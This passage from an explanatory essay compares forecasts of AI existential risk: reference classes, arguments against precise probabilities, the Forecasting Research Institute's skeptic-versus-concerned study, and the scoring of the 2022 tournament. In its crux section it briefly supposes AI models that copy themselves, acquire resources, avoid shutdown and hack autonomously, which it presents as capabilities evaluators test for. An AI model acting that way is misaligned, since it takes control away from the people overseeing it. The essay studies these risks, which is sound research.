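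Distrust of long arguments also lowers the estimate less than it might seem to. Suppose a forecaster thinks the argument is 90 percent likely to be worthless, but puts the risk at 20 percent if it is sound. The overall risk is still at least 2 percent, about five times the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent. To reach that median while keeping the 20 percent figure, the forecaster would have to be 98 percent sure that the argument is worthless.

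The third rejoinder is that people have raised false alarms about technology many times before. algon33's *the doomers were right* sets out this argument to dispute it. Its examples include fears that television would destroy people's ability to read and that coffee shops would destroy the social order. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes how, after the First World War, writers across the West suddenly worried that ever more powerful weapons would end civilisation. Blake's example was Y2K, the fear that computers would fail in 2000 because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year.

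A list of failed alarms isn't a base rate, because it leaves out the warnings that came true and the disasters that nobody predicted. Some of the alarms on the list were also partly right. Machines did put many hand weavers out of work. People who feared that another industrial war would end civilisation were wrong, but the war soon came and killed tens of millions. Y2K is hard to classify. Programmers spent years fixing the problem, so the warning may have prevented a disaster, but some countries that did little also had few failures.

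The list does show that people often raise alarms about technologies that turn out to be safe, so an alarm about AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. But this doesn't show that AI is safe, and a forecaster who ignores the alarm completely still has to estimate the risk from something else.

### Choosing a reference class

So far AI has been classed as a technology, a more capable species and the subject of an alarm. Any event belongs to many classes, which can have very different base rates. This is called the reference class problem. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, illustrate it with car insurance. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from everyone in the same city, or only from people of the same age with the same type of car. People in the narrower class are more similar to the driver, but there are fewer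 of them, and the narrowest class contains only the driver.

For ordinary events, the choice of reference class often makes little difference. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an insurer's estimates might vary by 20 percent. The choice is harder for political events. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock on Greece's possible exit from the euro, which forecasters could treat as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, the averages in Freitas-Groff's table differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

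Critics of reference classes call the resulting argument "reference-class tennis", in which each side proposes its preferred class and they end up debating the features of AI anyway. Freitas-Groff also discusses an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who complains that people use the phrase "outside view" to end a conversation. When someone objects that a class doesn't fit, he says, they reply that base rates always feel wrong and work anyway.

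Freitas-Groff accepts much of this but argues that the reference classes are still a useful starting point. Some are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows what a forecaster has to believe to reach a high or low figure. Forecasters can also use them to test parts of the inside-view argument. For example, if intelligent agents in general tend to gather resources, people and other animals should do so too.

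That seems right, but it makes the outside view less of an alternative to the inside view than it first appears. To decide whether AI belongs with printing presses or with early humans, a forecaster has to judge whether it will have goals and how well people will control them, which are the same questions the inside view tries to answer.

### The case against precise probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor take a third position, that no reference class fits AI extinction and no one can justify a specific probability. They reject animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as guides because none helps predict whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

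Narayanan and Kapoor consider two other ways to justify a probability estimate. One is to derive it from a reliable theory. This partly works for asteroids, because astronomers can use thousands of small impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones, but no such theory exists for technological progress and politics. The other is to trust forecasters with good track records. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and that errors about very rare events would hardly show up in a track record.

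One thought experiment compares two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second never reports less than 1 percent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of detecting that the first is more accurate. Under another, it would take about a trillion. A superforecaster's record therefore can't show whether the probability of extinction from AI is 1 percent or one in a million.

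Narayanan and Kapoor direct this argument at government policy, where officials have to justify burdensome restrictions to the people affected. They don't object to forecasting as research. Their argument is a strong case against treating 0.38 percent or 3 percent as a measurement. But governments still have to decide what to do, even if they decide to do nothing. Carlsmith writes that actions often express "bets" about the future even when nobody has made an explicit forecast.

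Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes reporting ignorance separately instead of including it in a single probability. In one example, a die has three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three sides that nobody has seen. Only one side in six definitely has a star, so Lohn sets the Belief in rolling a star at 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. Someone who considered only the visible sides would put the probability at 1/3.

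Applied to AI, this method can make two very different forecasts look more alike. The skeptics in the 2023 study began with a median of about 0.1 percent for existential catastrophe, a category that includes extinction and permanent collapse, and the concerned group began with 25 percent. Lohn shows that both figures are compatible with the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05 percent:

| | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
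|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

The probability here is the evidence for catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against it, leaving out what is unknown. In this example, the groups disagree only about the amount of evidence against catastrophe. Lohn doubts that the real groups differed only in this way, because the concerned participants thought the history of species was positive evidence of danger.

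The example helps explain the two forms of the novelty reply. Someone who decides that the record of past technologies is irrelevant reclassifies some of the evidence against catastrophe as ignorance. This makes catastrophe more plausible without adding any evidence for it. The calculated probability can still jump, as it does between the two rows, because the formula compares two small quantities. A figure of 25 percent based on so little evidence should carry less weight than one based on a great deal.

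Lohn acknowledges that the method requires experts to estimate their own ignorance, which may be no easier than estimating a probability, and that there are several rules for combining their answers. In one example, two experts are 15 and 20 percent confident of catastrophe. Their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32 percent if the remaining 85 and 80 percent represent ignorance, but about 3 or 4 percent, depending on the rule, if they represent confidence that no catastrophe will happen.

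In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent. His estimate draws on both the inside and outside views, but the argument behind it is an inside-view one. It starts with a 65 percent chance that it will become possible and affordable to build the relevant systems by 2070 and an 80 percent chance that there will then be strong incentives to do so.

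Carlsmith also lists two doubts that he calls "outside view". One is that the whole picture feels like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of the future like this are generally wrong. The other is that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. Only the first doubt relies on a reference class, and he gives no count of cases for it. The second is a correction for possible bias and doesn't involve a base rate. Carlsmith says he tried to "hazily incorporate" both into his probabilities, but he doesn't say how much they lowered the result.

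## Later tests of the two sides

Waiting until 2100 to learn which side was right is impractical, so the Forecasting Research Institute looked for earlier evidence. In 2023 it asked people who disagreed about AI risk what would change their minds by 2030, and in 2025 it scored the tournament forecasts whose dates had passed.

### The 2023 follow-up study

The skeptics and the concerned group worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results as a report in 2024 and in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction by AI below 1 percent in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each to put it above 10 percent. Because the organisers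 chose groups that disagreed sharply, the study's medians don't represent the views of superforecasters or AI experts in general.

Participants in the 2023 study forecast existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. A collapse counted as permanent if it began before 2100 and kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The XPT asked about extinction, which it defined as any fall below 5,000 people. A permanent collapse with 900,000 survivors would therefore count in the 2023 study but not in the XPT, and the reverse is true of a fall to 4,000 people followed by a recovery.

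| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The most worried skeptic's final estimate of the risk was still lower than that of the least worried member of the concerned group. The arguments also had little to do with the small changes in estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public responded to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4.

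Some critics blamed the XPT's failure to persuade on shallow discussion. That explanation fits the follow-up study less well, because the median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. In a survey at the end, each side also summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

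The difficulty of killing the last survivors doesn't explain the gap either. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1 percent, while the concerned group's was 32 percent. The skeptics thought this several times likelier than existential catastrophe. They didn't find their own figures reassuring, and one of them, Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

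### Whether AI timelines explain the gap

The XPT's exit survey offers one test of whether superforecasters give low estimates simply because they don't expect advanced AI soon. Assuming human-level AI by 2070 raised the superforecasters' median only to 1 percent and the experts' to 6 percent. Agreement about the date would therefore reduce the experts' median only from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, and it would widen the difference between them from about 1.8 to 5 percentage points.

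The 2023 study provides even stronger evidence against this explanation. Participants estimated the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. The skeptics' median was 90 percent and the concerned group's was 88 percent. Yet the skeptics put the chance of existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand.

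The two groups did disagree about what would happen next. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said never. The skeptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that machines would take much longer to master physical work than mental work. They also gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision, while the concerned group gave 4 percent. The important timeline is therefore how long it takes to get from powerful AI to AI that no longer depends on people.

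The groups look much closer over a longer period. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or average self-reported wellbeing falling below 4 out of 10.

| When the first such outcome happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
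| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies a 30 percent chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years for the skeptics and 40 percent for the concerned group. (The skeptics' column adds up to more than 100 percent because each figure is a separate median.)

The two groups still disagreed about extinction. The study split extinction before 2100 into three routes: people causing it with AI, AI causing it on purpose, and AI causing it by accident. The skeptics' medians for these add up to 0.06 percent, so nearly all of their 7.6 percent is for disasters that humanity would survive. The concerned group's medians add up to 15.5 percent, close to half of their 35 percent. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study complained that its focus on extinction was confusing, because they thought extremely bad outcomes from AI were perhaps five times as likely as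 extinction.

The table also shows that the skeptics relied little on the clean record of past technologies. They gave AI a 30 percent chance of doing severe harm within a thousand years, and a forecaster who found that record strongly reassuring would be unlikely to go so high. Their low figure for this century depends more on their belief that large changes take a long time.

Participants disagreed about which side explosive economic growth would support. They forecast the probability that, in some year by 2070, world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15 percent. The concerned group's median forecast was 43 percent and the skeptics' was 2 percent, and the two groups' individual forecasts didn't overlap. Ten of the 22 participants said that such growth would make them more worried about existential catastrophe, while eight said it would make them less worried, since it might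 show that people could control very capable systems. The other four wouldn't have changed their estimates.

### The best shared crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk. Participants and organisers proposed about 250, and the group made forecasts on the most promising. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a yes and the chance of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated what each person's estimate of catastrophe would have to be if the answer was no.

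The question that did most to bring the two sides together concerned METR, an organisation then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could do all of the following:

- devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help
- acquire the resources they need
- avoid being shut down when running "in the wild"

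The evidence had to come from real conditions or a close simulation. The median skeptic put the chance of a yes at 1 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent.

Even this question would close only about 5 percent of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the calculation with one skeptic, Blake, and one concerned participant, Yael:

| | Chance of a yes | Risk now | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
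|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

A yes would widen the gap between them to about 30 percentage points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A no would narrow it to about 19 points. The study combines their forecasts into a 22 percent chance of a yes, so the expected gap is about 21.5 points, compared with 22.7 now.

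The figure is so small for an arithmetic reason. Yael's two possible future estimates, weighted by Yael's 31.5 percent chance of a yes, average out to Yael's present estimate, as they must for anyone whose forecasts are consistent. The expected gap in percentage points would therefore not shrink if both of them accepted Yael's chance of a yes. It shrinks because the combined figure makes a no more likely than Yael thinks. Most of the convergence comes from the concerned group becoming less worried if years pass without these abilities appearing.

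Consistency also limits how much the skeptics can expect to learn from any question. A person who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't think there is more than a 10 percent chance that they will later raise it to 1 percent, or the average of their possible future estimates would exceed 0.1 percent. The median skeptic said a yes on the METR question would raise their estimate to 1 percent, which is a large change, but the median concerned participant would still be at 25 percent. Some of the concerned group thought a yes might be mildly good news, since it would mean evaluators had caught the problem in time.

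A related question was whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million to develop, after it showed power-seeking behaviour such as autonomous hacking. The median skeptic put the chance at 5 percent, but even if this happened, their estimate of existential catastrophe would rise only to 0.2 percent.

Another candidate crux shows how a major AI advance could barely change this dispute. Participants in the 2023 study forecast whether an AI system would solve one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems, by 2030. The skeptics gave this a 20 percent chance and the concerned group 10 percent. The skeptics put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.12 percent if an AI solved one of the problems by then and 0.10 percent if none did. The concerned group's estimate was slightly lower if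 an AI solved one, at 20 percent compared with about 24. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

The groups disagreed even more about whose opinion would count as evidence. Of the questions due to be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves had changed their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would drop to 6 percent, while the median skeptic wouldn't move.

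All these conditional forecasts are fragile. One question was about two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. If both happened, the concerned participants' median estimate of the risk was 37 percent when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17 percent when they spent about an hour. People may also misjudge what will change their minds. The concerned group expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several members lowered theirs during the study because governments had begun to take notice.

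### How the 2022 forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The institute's scores appear in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate overall, but both groups had underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

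| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the olympiad result had been 2035, and the experts' had been 2030.

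The superforecasters' expectation of slow change worked better on climate technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts predicted $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would be removing from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. A general tendency to expect slow change would produce this pattern of larger errors on AI and smaller ones on climate technology.

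The scoring also offers some support for simple base rates. Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two crude rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A no-change rule should do well on such questions, but it is a poor guide to quantities that are rising quickly, as AI test scores were.

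The institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so the forecasters' accuracy gave no reason to favour either side. This also weakens the case for relying on the tournament's best reciprocal scorers, who were good at predicting other people's answers and had given unusually low estimates of AI extinction.

The misses on AI are still a good reason to distrust AI forecasts that assume the usual pace of change, including the skeptics' date of 2450. However, the misses are not fully independent, because a forecaster who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have got all four of the institute's AI questions wrong for the same reason.

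More importantly, the chance that a capable AI would kill everyone depends on what it would try to do, whether people could stop it, and how hard it would be to reach the last survivors. A test score doesn't measure that chance. By the superforecasters' answers in the exit survey, the risk would rise only to about 1 percent even if human-level AI were certain to arrive by 2070. A critic who puts the risk at 10 percent must also show that the superforecasters misjudged what would happen after such AI arrives. Their record on benchmarks gives some reason to suspect this, since they may underestimate how quickly an AI could gain power, but it doesn't show how far off they might be.

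### Newer estimates of the risk

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Superforecasters on this panel no longer reliably expect slower AI progress than the experts do. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that superforecasters expected AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80 percent success, by 2028. The experts' median was 2030. Over the previous nine months, both groups had also raised their expectations of AI's overall impact.

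In May and June 2026, the panel made forecasts about large-scale harm from AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. Superforecasters evidently don't have a general tendency to dismiss harm from AI.

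For much larger disasters, the institute asked about two versions of the future. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years were:

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
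|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The summary has no matching figures for superforecasters, and the question wasn't about extinction. The XPT's AI experts had estimated a 12 percent chance of the same kind of catastrophe by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. The two panels had different members, so the comparison doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

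The LEAP experts' estimate for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. In the 2022 exit survey, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction was a little over four times as high when they assumed human-level AI by 2070. In both cases, forecasters considered disaster several times more likely with faster AI, but still quite unlikely. The LEAP forecasters who explained their reasoning agreed that speed is dangerous because it gives society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act.

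More of the XPT's questions come due in 2030, as do most of the cruxes from the 2023 study. One XPT question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written widely on AI risk, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and the domain experts gave it 9 percent.
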